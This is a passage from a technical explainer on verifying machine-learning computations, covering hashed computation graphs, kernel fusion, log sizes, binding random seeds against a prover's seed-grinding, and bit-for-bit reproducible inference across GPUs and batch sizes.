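A verifier may want to check only part of the graph. In TAO, such a part is a slice S of consecutive operators. The prover publishes the positions where S starts and ends, Merkle proofs for its operators and weights, one hash for the tensors that enter it, and one for the tensors that leave it. If the entering tensors are z1, z2 and so on, their hash is

h_in = H(H(z1) ‖ H(z2) ‖ …)

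The prover computes h_out from the leaving tensors in the same way.

Only h1 enters the slice that contains m and h2, and only h2 leaves it, so h_in = H(H(h1)) and h_out = H(H(h2)). The verifier checks the h1 and h2 it receives against these two hashes, and checks W2 against r_w.

With larger slices, the order of the tensors matters again. Most language models have skip connections, which carry a tensor past several operators and then add it back. A slice that starts partway along a skip connection has two incoming tensors of the same shape, so everyone has to list them in the same order. The order of the operators that produced the tensors is a natural choice.

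The paper's formula defines the outgoing set as the operators outside S that receive something from S, which in this example would be y. But the surrounding text treats the outgoing tensors as those that S produces, which are the ones needed for a check.

### Putting the hashes inside the nodes

TAO's two roots suit a finished model. During training the weights change at every step, so a weight root is out of date after one step. Arun and colleagues designed Verde with training in mind. It represents each training step as a separate graph and stores the tensor hashes inside the nodes. The graph contains the forward pass (which computes the output), the backward pass (which computes the gradients), and the updates to the weights and optimizer state. Software can derive this whole graph from the forward pass alone.

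The last operator of the small network is enough to show this. Suppose training tries to make y smaller, so the gradient at y is dy = 1, and suppose the learning rate is 0.01. Leaving out the gradient that goes back to h2, the nodes are:

| Node | Hashes of inputs | Hash of output | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | H(h2), H(W3) | H(y) | 12 |
| backward | H(h2), H(dy) | H(dW3) | (12, 0) |
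| update | H(W3), H(dW3) | H(W3′) | (0.88, 1) |

H(h2) appears in both the forward and the backward node because the backward pass reuses the h2 that the forward pass saved. A prover who computed the gradient from a different h2 would have to put a different hash in the backward node, and the mismatch would be visible without any computation.

The Merkle root over the step's nodes also commits to the new weights, because the update nodes contain the weights' hashes. The next step begins with a node that loads W3′, and the hash of W3′ must appear in the previous step's tree.

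This binds far more than TAO's graph root does, but it takes more computation because every tensor in a recorded step needs a hash. Hashing just the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 32-bit precision took Arun and colleagues around 15 seconds on a machine with an Apple M3 chip. Trainers in Verde therefore record only some of the steps and fill in the others if there is a dispute. The root changes with every step, so no outsider can publish it in advance. The verifier has to separately compare the operators and connections in the nodes with the client's model.

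### Agreeing on an order and on names

Most graphs have many valid orders. In an attention layer, three multiplications produce the "query", "key" and "value" tensors from the same input. None depends on the others, so they can go in any of six orders. A model with 32 such layers has at least 6³², or about 8 × 10²⁴, valid orders, and nearly every one gives a different root. TAO and Verde both sort the operators so that each comes after the ones that supply its inputs, but all of these orders satisfy that rule. The parties therefore also need a tie-break, such as always taking the alphabetically first operator among those whose inputs are ready.

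That only works if they agree on the names. TAO's signatures include names, so renaming h1 changes two leaves, those for h1 and for m, which refers to it. Tools that record a graph from a running program usually generate names as they go, and a new software version may generate different ones. Programmers can also write the same call in several ways. For example, the dropout rate can be a plain second argument or a keyword argument, p = 0.5, and the two versions have different signatures.

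One solution is to name each operator by a hash of what it does and where its inputs come from:

id(h1) = H(matmul ‖ id(x) ‖ id(W1))

A tool's choice of labels then no longer matters, and sorting by these identifiers can break ties. But two dropout operators with the same input and rate would get the same identifier even though they draw different random numbers, so the formula needs an extra field to distinguish them.

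It is much simpler for the model's owner to publish one graph file and for everyone else to use its order and names, as TAO essentially does. An auditor who independently exports the graph from the source code still has to reconcile the order and names before comparing it with the published one.

### When the chip runs something else

The declared graph describes the mathematics. A GPU runs a series of kernels, which are programs that the CPU launches on it, and these often don't match the graph's operators one to one.

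The same operator can use different kernels, because NVIDIA's matrix library picks a kernel to suit the size of the inputs. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) counted up to seven differently named kernels for a single operator of Llama-3-8B across the tested settings when the model was processing prompts. When it generated tokens one at a time, each ordinary matrix multiplication always used the same kernel.

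Compilers and hand-written libraries also fuse several operators into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. A declared graph might describe attention as a multiplication, a softmax (which turns scores into proportions) and another multiplication. The widely used kernel FlashAttention-2 does all three steps at once and never stores the full matrix of scores. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found that FlashAttention-2 reduced kernel launches for one pass through a small Llama model from 850 to 791.

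In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write "megakernels", an extreme form of fusion that generates a token in a single launch, where current serving software needs 280 to 448. The only intermediate tensors that must reach the GPU's main memory are those in the key/value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse.

A compiler can also rearrange the mathematics. In the small network, it could multiply W1 by W2 in advance, which gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, 4). Multiplying x by this matrix gives (6, 9), the correct value of m, but the run never produces h1. If the record requires H(h1), the prover has to compute h1 separately just to hash it, even though the run didn't use h1 to produce y.

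Yao and colleagues accept fusion and reordering, because TAO compares results within rounding tolerances and these changes normally stay inside them. They reject changes to the mathematics itself, such as undeclared quantization or skipping the last layers, unless the prover commits to them as a separate graph. This division is sensible for a tolerance check, but a bitwise replay needs more detail because a different kernel may round differently.

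The graph can also be coarser, with hashes only for tensors that exist in memory. For a megakernel, those are the key/value cache tensors, one key and one value per layer, so a 32-layer model would have 64 intermediate hashes per token. Li and colleagues' test program reads these tensors layer by layer to find where a faulty megakernel first goes wrong. The alternative is to commit to the graph after compilation, which is closer to what the chip runs, but then someone has to show that the compiler translated the model correctly. Coarse operators look more practical for checks between parties with different software.

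The kernels themselves can also be bound. At each launch, *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records a hash of the kernel's code, the number and grouping of its threads, and the place in the CPU program that launched it. The launch location exposes an attacker who launches an approved kernel in the wrong place, which is the weight-swapping trick applied to code.

WarpGuard is designed to catch hacked software, not a dishonest owner, and it trusts the operating system and the GPU driver. Its 64-bit hash isn't cryptographic, so a prover could probably construct two kernels with the same hash. WarpGuard also doesn't hash tensors. On a small embedded board, the lighter of its two modes slowed eight AI models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, though this includes the time spent tracing the execution path inside each kernel.

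### What export formats fix

Standard model-exchange formats settle some of these questions. Arun and colleagues use ONNX, which stores the operators in dependency order and records which version of the operator definitions applies, so the meaning of an operator such as "Softmax" is fixed. StableHLO, which several machine-learning frameworks can produce, has a written specification for every operation. PyTorch's torch.export turns a Python program into a graph of lower-level PyTorch operators and lists which graph inputs are which weights. This conversion removes many of the differences in how programmers write the same call.

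None of the three formats guarantees that two exports of the same model will have the same bytes, so the parties still need to share one file or agree on an encoding. They also don't specify how a chip carries out an operator. For example, StableHLO's specification lets each implementation choose the order in which it adds the terms of a long sum.

### Declaring the graph before or during the run

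TAO's graph root assumes that the graph is known in advance. In their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne consider two ways for a developer to declare a computation to the processor that checks it:

- With a static declaration, the developer describes all operations and data transfers before the run. The processor can reject a forbidden workload before it starts, then check that the chip follows the description.
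- With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The processor logs the operations and periodically checks whether the log so far complies with the rules.

A static declaration, meaning a list of operations written before the run, works for a dense network, which applies all its weights to every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks two out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs per token in every layer. The pair is unknown until the router has run, so a static declaration cannot specify the right operations.

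The developer could declare a static graph in which every expert processes every token and zeros cancel the unwanted results, but the model would then do the computation that routing is meant to avoid. It is better to declare a single operator that takes the weights of all the experts and a tensor of the router's choices. The graph is then fixed, and the hash of that tensor binds the routing. This works well on one chip, but in large models the experts sit on different chips. The router's choices then also determine which data move between chips, and Petrie and Aarne's static declaration has to list those transfers.

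Another advantage of a dynamic log is that it contains only the steps the chip took, whereas no method can predict in general what a program with loops and branches will do. However, the processor may discover a violation only after part of the forbidden work is done.

Routing also makes the log sensitive to rounding. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change the router's choice and every operation that depends on it. Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance, such as picking the alphabetically first of the near-equal options.

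### How large would the log be?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator (an AI chip such as a GPU) runs about ten kernels per second and that a description of each takes 1 KB, so each accelerator adds 10 KB per second to the log. A job on 100,000 accelerators would add 1 GB per second, or about 86 TB per day. A million would add 10 GB per second, which Petrie and Aarne say is more than a solid-state drive can write. They conclude that no single device could hold the whole graph and that the checking would have to be spread over many devices.

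Ten kernels per second is far too low for inference. The table shows launch rates on NVIDIA's H100. The first four rows are calculated from measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, and the last from measurements in Chen's *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and the others are dense.

| Workload | Launches | Time | Launches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
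| Llama-3.2-1B, 512-token prompt | 850 | 22 ms | 39,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8,192-token prompt | about 850 | 586 ms | 1,450 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ten generated tokens | about 8,450 | 188 ms | 45,000 |
| OLMoE-1B/7B, 512-token prompt | 13,741 | 260.5 ms | 53,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one generated token | about 283 | 14.83 ms | 19,000 |

At 1 KB per launch, 19,000 to 53,000 launches per second produce 19 to 53 MB per second on each accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that is 1.9 to 5.3 TB per second, thousands of times the original estimate.

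Training probably has lower launch rates, because each kernel processes more data. The long prompt in the second row is the closest comparison, and at that rate 100,000 accelerators would log 145 GB per second. At ten launches per second, the average kernel would have to last a tenth of a second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so in that time it could multiply two 37,000 × 37,000 matrices. Few operators in a language model are that large, and many are tiny. Lindenmeier and colleagues ran a scientific benchmark on their much slower board that launched one long-running kernel over and over, and even that had 56 launches per second.

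These rates strengthen Petrie and Aarne's conclusion, but the log doesn't have to store 1 KB for every launch. Vellaisamy and colleagues found only 77 different kernel names among 8,475 launches for the small Llama model. Serving software often records the sequence of launches for one token and replays it for the next, so the log could store the sequence once and refer to it afterward. A megakernel shortens the list of launches further.

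Tensor hashes look like random bytes and don't compress. If each launch produces one new tensor, 45,000 launches per second need 1.4 MB of hashes per second. A Merkle tree solves the storage problem by letting the prover keep only one 32-byte root per token. The small Llama model generated about 53 tokens per second, so its roots take 1.7 KB per second. For 100,000 accelerators this comes to 170 MB per second, well below the original estimate. The prover would still have to hash every intermediate tensor during the run. If it then discarded the hashes, it could rebuild them only from a replay that gives exactly the same bits.

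## How is randomness bound?

In the small network, the entry for the dropout step includes H(r), which binds the random state that a verifier needs to replay it.

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data, vary the examples (such as by cropping images at random positions) and choose which entries dropout removes. Dropout is normally off during inference, but a language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Cankaya's list of what to record for a bitwise replay of inference leaves out this sampling step, so replaying the generated text also requires recording the random state and the sampling settings. Some operators use random numbers without making this obvious. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of `torch.svd_lowrank`, which computes an approximate matrix factorization and can return different results for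 the same input.

### Why a seed is not enough

Computers produce random numbers with a generator, a fixed procedure that starts from an integer called the seed. Programmers often record only the seed, but the same seed can produce different numbers for several reasons.

Besides the seed, the number of earlier draws affects which random number a program gets. *Pseudorandom numbers*, a guide for the array library JAX, shows the older library NumPy producing 0.5488 and then 0.7152 from seed 0. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, so the program picks "yes" if the next random number is below 0.6. If another part of the program has already drawn the first number, the program uses the second and picks "no". A verifier who knows the seed but not about the earlier draw would use the first number and get "yes".

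The numbers drawn also depend on the generator's algorithm. In the PyTorch forum thread *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated by different devices?*, a user set the seed to 10 and drew three numbers on each device. The CPU gave −0.6014, −1.0122 and −0.3023, and the GPU gave −0.1029, 1.6810 and −0.2708, because PyTorch uses a different generator for each. New software versions can also change the numbers. An older edition of PyTorch's *Reproducibility* warns that identical results are not guaranteed across releases, and JAX changed its generator's default behavior in version 0.5.0.

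Finally, a program has to assign the numbers to the entries of a tensor. NumPy gives the same three numbers whether a program draws them one at a time or all at once. JAX doesn't guarantee this. With key 42, drawing three numbers at once gives −0.0283, 0.4671 and 0.2957, while splitting the key into three and drawing one number from each gives 0.0759, 0.6058 and 0.4323.

On a GPU, which random number each tensor entry gets can depend on the hardware. PyTorch gives each GPU thread its own stream of numbers. With four threads, the first four entries of a tensor get the first number from each thread, and the fifth entry gets the second number from thread 0. With six threads, the fifth entry gets the first number from thread 4 instead. Two GPUs that run these different thread counts with the same seed therefore produce the same first four entries, but later entries can differ.

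This probably explains the forum thread *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*. A user's laptop and a cloud GPU produced the same first 10,240 numbers and different ones after that, which would fit a smaller GPU running 10,240 threads. The advice in another thread, *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, was that the same seed, PyTorch version and CUDA version should give consistent numbers on different GPUs, but the example there draws only one number, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

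### How a counter-based generator works

A conventional generator keeps an internal state that changes with each draw, so a program normally has to generate the first 999 numbers to get the thousandth. *Parallel Random Numbers* (Salmon et al., 2011) proposed generators that compute the thousandth number directly from a key and a counter set to 1,000. The key selects one of many sequences, and the counter selects a position in that sequence. PyTorch uses one of these generators, Philox, on NVIDIA GPUs.

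Philox scrambles the counter in several rounds. In the simplest version, it splits the counter into two halves, L and R, and each round does the following:

1. Multiply R by a fixed odd number M. The product is twice as long as R, so split it into a high half and a low half.
2. The low half becomes the new L.
3. XOR the high half with the key and the old L. The result becomes the new R.
4. Add a constant to the key for the next round.

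A toy version with four-bit numbers (0 to 15) shows the arithmetic. Let M = 11, and let the key start at 9 and grow by 5 each round, wrapping around at 16. Counter 4 starts as L = 0 and R = 4. ⊕ stands for XOR.

| Round | Key | R × 11 | High and low half | New L | New R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 44 | 2 and 12 | 12 | 2 ⊕ 9 ⊕ 0 = 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 121 | 7 and 9 | 9 | 7 ⊕ 14 ⊕ 12 = 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 55 | 3 and 7 | 7 | 3 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 9 = 9 |

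The output is (7, 9). If dropout keeps entries whose numbers are below 8, it keeps the first entry and drops the second, which is the mask in the small network. For that network, r could therefore consist of the name of this toy generator, key 9 and counter 4. Counter 5 gives (5, 7), which keeps both entries, and counter 6 gives (12, 14), which drops both.

The common full-size version, Philox-4×32-10, has a 128-bit counter, a 64-bit key and ten rounds. Each round does two multiplications side by side and swaps numbers between them, and each counter value yields four 32-bit random numbers. Salmon and colleagues found that seven rounds were enough to pass all their statistical tests, but recommend ten for safety. Every round is reversible, so different counters never give the same set of four numbers under the same key.

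### Regenerating one dropout mask

Suppose a verifier wants to check one dropout operator in step 5,000 of a training run.

If the run used a conventional generator, the verifier needs a copy of its state from just before the operator ran. For the Mersenne Twister, which NumPy's older interface uses, the state is 624 integers and a position, about 2.5 kilobytes. Without a saved state, the verifier can start from the seed and discard all the earlier numbers. This doesn't require replaying the network if the verifier knows how many numbers the run had drawn. If each step had 64 dropout operators on 4,096 × 4,096 tensors, the verifier would have to discard about 5.4 trillion numbers after about 5,000 steps. At the speed Salmon and colleagues measured, this would take one processor core about four hours.

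If the run used Philox, the verifier needs only the key, the starting counter and the rule that assigns numbers to tensor entries. PyTorch tracks the position in the sequence with an integer called the offset. In *rng_prims.py*, from Debian's PyTorch 2.6 source, how far a draw advances the offset depends on the tensor's shape. It is simplest to record the offset for every random operator, so that the verifier doesn't have to work it out from all the earlier shapes.

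A program can also keep hidden state alongside a counter-based generator. AMD's version of Philox stores the last block of four outputs, the current position in that block and sometimes a leftover normally distributed number, because it generates normally distributed numbers in pairs. A record taken in the middle of a block has to include all of this state.

JAX avoids hidden state by making the program pass a key to every random function. The function doesn't change the key, so calling it again with the same key gives the same numbers. To get new numbers, the program splits the key. The JAX design hashes the key with 0 to make the first new key and with 1 to make the second. The example training loop splits off a key for each step, and the network then splits that key among its layers. The verifier can quickly repeat these splits for step 5,000, or read the dropout layer's key directly from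 the record. A program can also mix the step number into a starting key to get the key for any step without going through the earlier ones.

Explicit keys also help when a graph's operators can run in more than one valid order. If two dropout operators share a conventional generator, swapping them gives each one the random numbers the other would have drawn. In JAX, each operator has its own key, so a compiler can schedule them in either order without changing their numbers.

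JAX's default generator produces the same random bits on CPUs, GPUs and Google's TPUs. Dropout masks are therefore also the same, since dropout only compares each random number with a threshold. Initial weights may differ, because converting random bits into normally distributed numbers uses functions that can round differently on different chips.

For PyTorch, a verifier with a different GPU can recreate the prover's assignment of random numbers in software if the record includes the thread count. Alternatively, the prover can save the mask, which takes one bit per entry, or about 2 MB for a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor. The verifier can then replay the operator on any device, but can't tell from the mask alone whether the prover chose it at random.

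### Where the random state goes in the record

A Philox key and counter take up 24 bytes, less than a 32-byte SHA-256 hash, so an operator's entry can contain them directly. The header can contain the generator's name, its version and the assignment rule. The backward pass has to use the same dropout mask as the forward pass, so both entries should contain the same r.

Apart from such deliberate reuse, the verifier should check that no pair of key and counter appears twice. A prover could use one r for dropout in every step, so that the same entries always drop out, and each step would still pass its own replay. Such repeats can also happen by accident. Salmon and colleagues mention an error in molecular simulations caused by failing to save and restore the generator's state properly.

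TAO's commitment does not include r, although Yao and colleagues fixed the seeds in their experiments. The graph root, which stays the same for every request, would cover a seed that is an argument of an operator. The omission matters little for a classifier, which draws no random numbers during inference. For sampled text, or for an image generator that starts from random noise, the prover should add r to the metadata or include the random numbers in x.

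### Who picks the seed?

A complete record of r doesn't prevent the prover from choosing r. In the small network, counters 4, 5 and 6 give the outputs 12, 30 and 0. All three pass a replay, so a prover who wants 30 can use counter 5.

Less likely outcomes take more tries. If each seed produces the desired outcome with probability p, the chance that at least one of n seeds does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. When the outcome is a single token, the search adds almost no computation, because the model computes the probabilities once and each further try needs only a new random number. A provider could search for seeds this way to make a chatbot recommend a particular product.

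Longer outputs are much harder to force with one seed. A sentence of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so no search will find a seed that produces it. But if the prover may pick a new seed for every token, it needs about ten tries per token, or 500 in total. The rules should therefore allow only one seed per response and require the prover to derive the counter from the token's position.

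There are three main ways to take the choice away from the prover.

**The verifier sends the seed after the prover commits to the weights, data and code.** Otherwise, the prover could adjust the data to suit the seed. A verifier who knows the model could also pick a seed that favors a certain result. To prevent this, the prover can commit to a secret number a, the verifier replies with b, and both use the hash H(a ‖ b) as the seed. The prover can still compute the result, dislike it and claim that the machine crashed, so an abandoned run has to count as a failed check.

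**The seed comes from public randomness.** Some services publish a fresh random number at fixed intervals. The prover commits to everything except the seed, waits for the next number and hashes it together with the commitment to get the seed. Anyone can check the seed later, which is useful when the parties don't trust each other. But the prover could commit to 5,000 slightly different jobs and reveal only the one with the most favorable seed, so the parties need a register of all commitments or a limit of one per job. Waiting for the next number would slow down a chatbot, but it hardly matters for a training run that takes weeks.

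**The seed is a hash of earlier commitments.** For example, the seed for a request could be H(r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x)). This requires no waiting and no third party. Yao and colleagues similarly suggest breaking ties between nearly equal options with a seed derived from committed public data. The method fails if the prover controls any of the bytes that go into the hash, because the prover could add a space to a training document, compute the new seed, and repeat until it finds one it likes.

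For inference with published weights and a customer's prompt, hashing earlier commitments works well because the prover controls none of the inputs. For training on the prover's own data, public randomness or a seed from the verifier is safer. In either case, the final seed should be the output of a cryptographic hash. Philox is not cryptographic, so a prover who could choose its key freely might be able to calculate a suitable key without trying many.

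### Fixing the initial weights and data order

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derived the seed for a training run from the training data. They wanted to stop a prover from claiming that a model trained on one dataset came from another. In an earlier method, described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the verifier checked that the initial weights appeared random and then repeated selected parts of the training. Choi and colleagues point out that a prover could pass such checks with initial weights close to the finished model. A prover could also design or reorder the data so that each update pushes the weights toward a target.

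Their seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ s_rand)

where d₁ to dₐ are the data points and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses. One public generator turns s into the initial weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. The verifier can recompute both from the hashes of the data. Changing a single bit of one data point gives completely different initial weights and a different order. The prover therefore can't tailor the data to the weights, because it doesn't know the weights until the data are final.

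The verifier also has to check that the run followed this order. If the record contains a hash of each batch, the verifier can check this directly by replaying the run. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier has only occasional copies of the weights, and use a statistical test based on memorization. A model fits data better just after training on them, so it should improve more than usual on the latest segment. The verifier samples points from that segment and counts how many improved by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, about half the points would, and the probability of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 0.00004.

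In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, memorization of each segment's data was usually strongest in the weights saved right after that segment. Running this test and a related one for skipped data on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

The scheme still lets the prover choose among about 4.3 billion values of s_rand. Choi and colleagues allow this so that developers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. The choice does little to help a prover make a second dataset produce the same final weights, but it does let the prover search for a favorable seed, at least when the prover can judge a seed without finishing the run. Replacing s_rand with public randomness would prevent this search.

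The argument that a prover can't find a second dataset is also informal. It depends on different initial weights leading to very different final weights, which is generally true of large networks but not of simple linear models. Choi and colleagues did not test the scheme against attacks on the initial weights or synthetic data, because they considered its design sufficient to rule them out.

The prover also needs the whole dataset before training starts. If data arrive in batches, it can compute a new seed for each batch, but the batches must be large. A batch of ten items has only about 3.6 million possible orders, few enough to search. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that it generates during training. In that case, the verifier could set one seed at the start and use the step number as part of the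 counter, so that the random numbers don't depend on data that don't exist yet.

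## When does an honest replay give the same bits?

A bitwise replay works only if the verifier's machine rounds every number exactly as the prover's machine did. Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Float32 keeps 24 binary digits, which means that near 100 million it can store only multiples of 8. Adding 1 to −10⁸ therefore gives −10⁸ again, and

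- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1
- 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

The first result has the bytes 00 00 80 3f and the second has 00 00 00 00, so their hashes are unrelated. The hashes would be just as unrelated if the results differed only in the last bit. A hash comparison can't distinguish a rounding difference from a false result, so a check that accepts small differences has to compare the numbers themselves.

Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, often with thousands of terms, and a program can add them in many orders. Multiplying the row (10⁸, 1, −10⁸, 1) by a column of ones should give 2, but float32 gives three different answers:

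| Order | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸) + 1 | 1 |
| Two halves | (10⁸ + 1) + (−10⁸ + 1) | 0 |
| Every other entry | (10⁸ − 10⁸) + (1 + 1) | 2 |

Real tensors rarely mix such large and small numbers, so the differences are usually tiny.

### Random order and fixed order

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Some kernels do this with atomic additions, in which each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Suppose three threads hold 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1. If they finish in that order, the total is 1. If the thread with the 1 finishes second, the total is 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸ in 32-bit floating point. The order depends on memory delays, clock speed and temperature, so two runs on the same machine can differ, and recording the setup doesn't prevent this.

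Chatbots rarely give varying answers to the same prompt because GPU threads add numbers in whatever order they finish, though this is commonly blamed. The kernels that a language model uses during inference normally add in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a short test that multiplies the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the bits are identical every time.

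But that order depends on the batch size. A server processes requests from many customers together, and its software picks kernels to suit the batch size. In the example above, a kernel might add from left to right when there are many requests, and split each sum into halves when there is only one request and part of the GPU would otherwise be idle. The customer would get 1 at a busy time and 0 at a quiet time. Anyone who knows the batch size can reproduce either result, but the customer doesn't know it.

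LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of differing outputs. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. Image generators have the same problem. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), nobody has yet evaluated a fix for them.

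### Cankaya's experiments

Cankaya tested how repeatable inference is on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two standard programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Both ran unmodified, without special settings for determinism. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. To compare text generation across setups, Cankaya fed the same tokens to each run, so that one differing token couldn't change the input for later ones. The comparisons used log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens) and, in Transformers, some internal tensors. vLLM's public interface exposes only the log-probabilities, so the evidence about its internal tensors is indirect.

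The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families and ran in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as they used the same GPU model, the same software, the same number format and its kernels, the same way of splitting matrices across GPUs, and the same batch size.

Some models with integer weights were an exception. Cankaya traced this to the kernels that convert the integer codes back to floating-point numbers. Qwen3-8B was repeatable in the AWQ format and in the GPTQ format with the Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM falls back on the exllama kernel, whose code contains atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. The large model Kimi-K2-Thinking was not repeatable either, because of its 4-bit weights.

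In another test, Qwen2.5-7B processed the same prompt ten times on each of seven GPU models. Runs on the same GPU model gave identical results. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, and two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 matched one another. All other pairs differed. Cankaya attributes this to boundaries between chip architectures, but the A40 and the A100 also differed, and NVIDIA classes both as Ampere. A record should therefore name the exact GPU model.

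Changing the batch size usually changed the bits, but changing the text of the other requests in the batch never did. Batch size had no effect when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. When it was generating text, neighboring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical bits, though less often as the text got longer.

Spreading a model's layers over one, two or four GPUs made no difference, because passing a tensor from one GPU to the next involves no arithmetic. On the A100, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal tensors by 1% to 5%.

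### Predicting a GPU's rounding on a CPU

A verifier may not own the prover's GPU model, so Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. It has to imitate several layers of hardware and software:

- **Tensor cores**, the circuits that multiply matrices. On an A100, each step adds eight products to a running total. The circuit aligns them to the largest one, cuts off the bits that don't fit into a 26-bit window, and adds the rest as integers. Other GPU models do this differently.
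- **Special functions** such as exponentials, which the GPU only approximates. Cankaya ran the exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table.
- **Kernels**, which determine the order in which the tensor cores' results are added.
- **The compiler**, which sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

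The test model was Qwen3-4B. On an A100 with a 4,000-token prompt, the emulator matched all 71 million elements of the attention block's intermediate tensors. It also matched the feed-forward block, the other main part of each layer, with no differences on the A100, L40, L40S or H100. A full pass through all 36 layers also matched on the A100.

These figures are for CUTLASS, a matrix library whose code NVIDIA publishes. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. With a 256-token prompt on an L40, 71% of the elements in one matrix product differed between the two libraries. Cankaya addressed this by querying cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape, then working out each kernel's order of addition. This left one known gap, a family of proprietary kernels that the H100 sometimes uses for short prompts. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the elements in one product were wrong.

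This is strong evidence that rounding on these GPUs is predictable, but it comes from one small dense model. Cankaya inspected the code of a mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator can't handle, which is encouraging but isn't a test. The experiments covered only inference on NVIDIA hardware.

Without an emulator, a verifier with a different GPU model loses much of this precision. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, using the wrong batch size made no more difference than changing the GPU. A different quantization format made a difference more than 20 times as large, so it was still easy to detect.

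### What has to be recorded

Cankaya concludes that a verifier can reproduce inference bit for bit, provided no kernel uses atomic additions on floating-point numbers, from five pieces of information:

1. the exact GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the format that the prover ran
3. the way the work was split across GPUs, given separately for processing prompts and generating text
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
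5. the batch size at each pass through the network

The first four fit in the record's header. The last should be recorded with each pass, and a single number is not always enough, because many servers process one customer's prompt in the same pass as they generate text for others. Cankaya says the record then also needs the length of each request and whether the server was reading that request's prompt or generating text for it.

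Xin and colleagues' work suggests that the record should also include where each stretch of processing began and ended, and which tokens came from the key/value cache. If a server reads 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50, it groups the numbers in the attention sums differently than if it had read all 150 at once. Servers also reuse the cache when a conversation continues.

The prover's overhead is tiny, but to check one request out of 64, the verifier has to run a batch of 64. It can fill the other 63 places with any text of the right length.

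### Making the batch size irrelevant

With batch-invariant kernels, a request gives the same bits in any batch, so the verifier can replay it without the other requests in its original batch. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 identical outputs with these kernels.

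The kernels always group the numbers in the same way. For example, if a kernel always adds neighboring numbers in pairs and then adds the partial sums in order, the row from the first table gives 0 at both busy and quiet times, although 0 isn't the exact answer. However, the kernel can no longer regroup the work to keep the whole GPU busy.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to recover most of the lost speed in attention. Normally one of the GPU's processors handles a whole sequence. When there are too few sequences to occupy all the processors, a second kernel spreads one sequence over several processors but keeps the same order of addition. DeepSeek-AI calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no measurement.

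Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the bits only because the software uses it to choose which kernel to run. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values that this choice depends on. The source code doesn't show which kernels give the same bits. For one mixture-of-experts model, 18 settings of a kernel gave identical bits, while two settings of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Detent's fixed values are tuned to each server's traffic, so the record must include them too.

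Fixing the shape of the batch is another option. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to a fixed shape, because most standard kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also uses standard kernels and fixes the batch size and layout for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at full speed, checks it against a reproducible computation and redoes any part that doesn't match.

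Estimates of what batch-invariant kernels cost vary widely:

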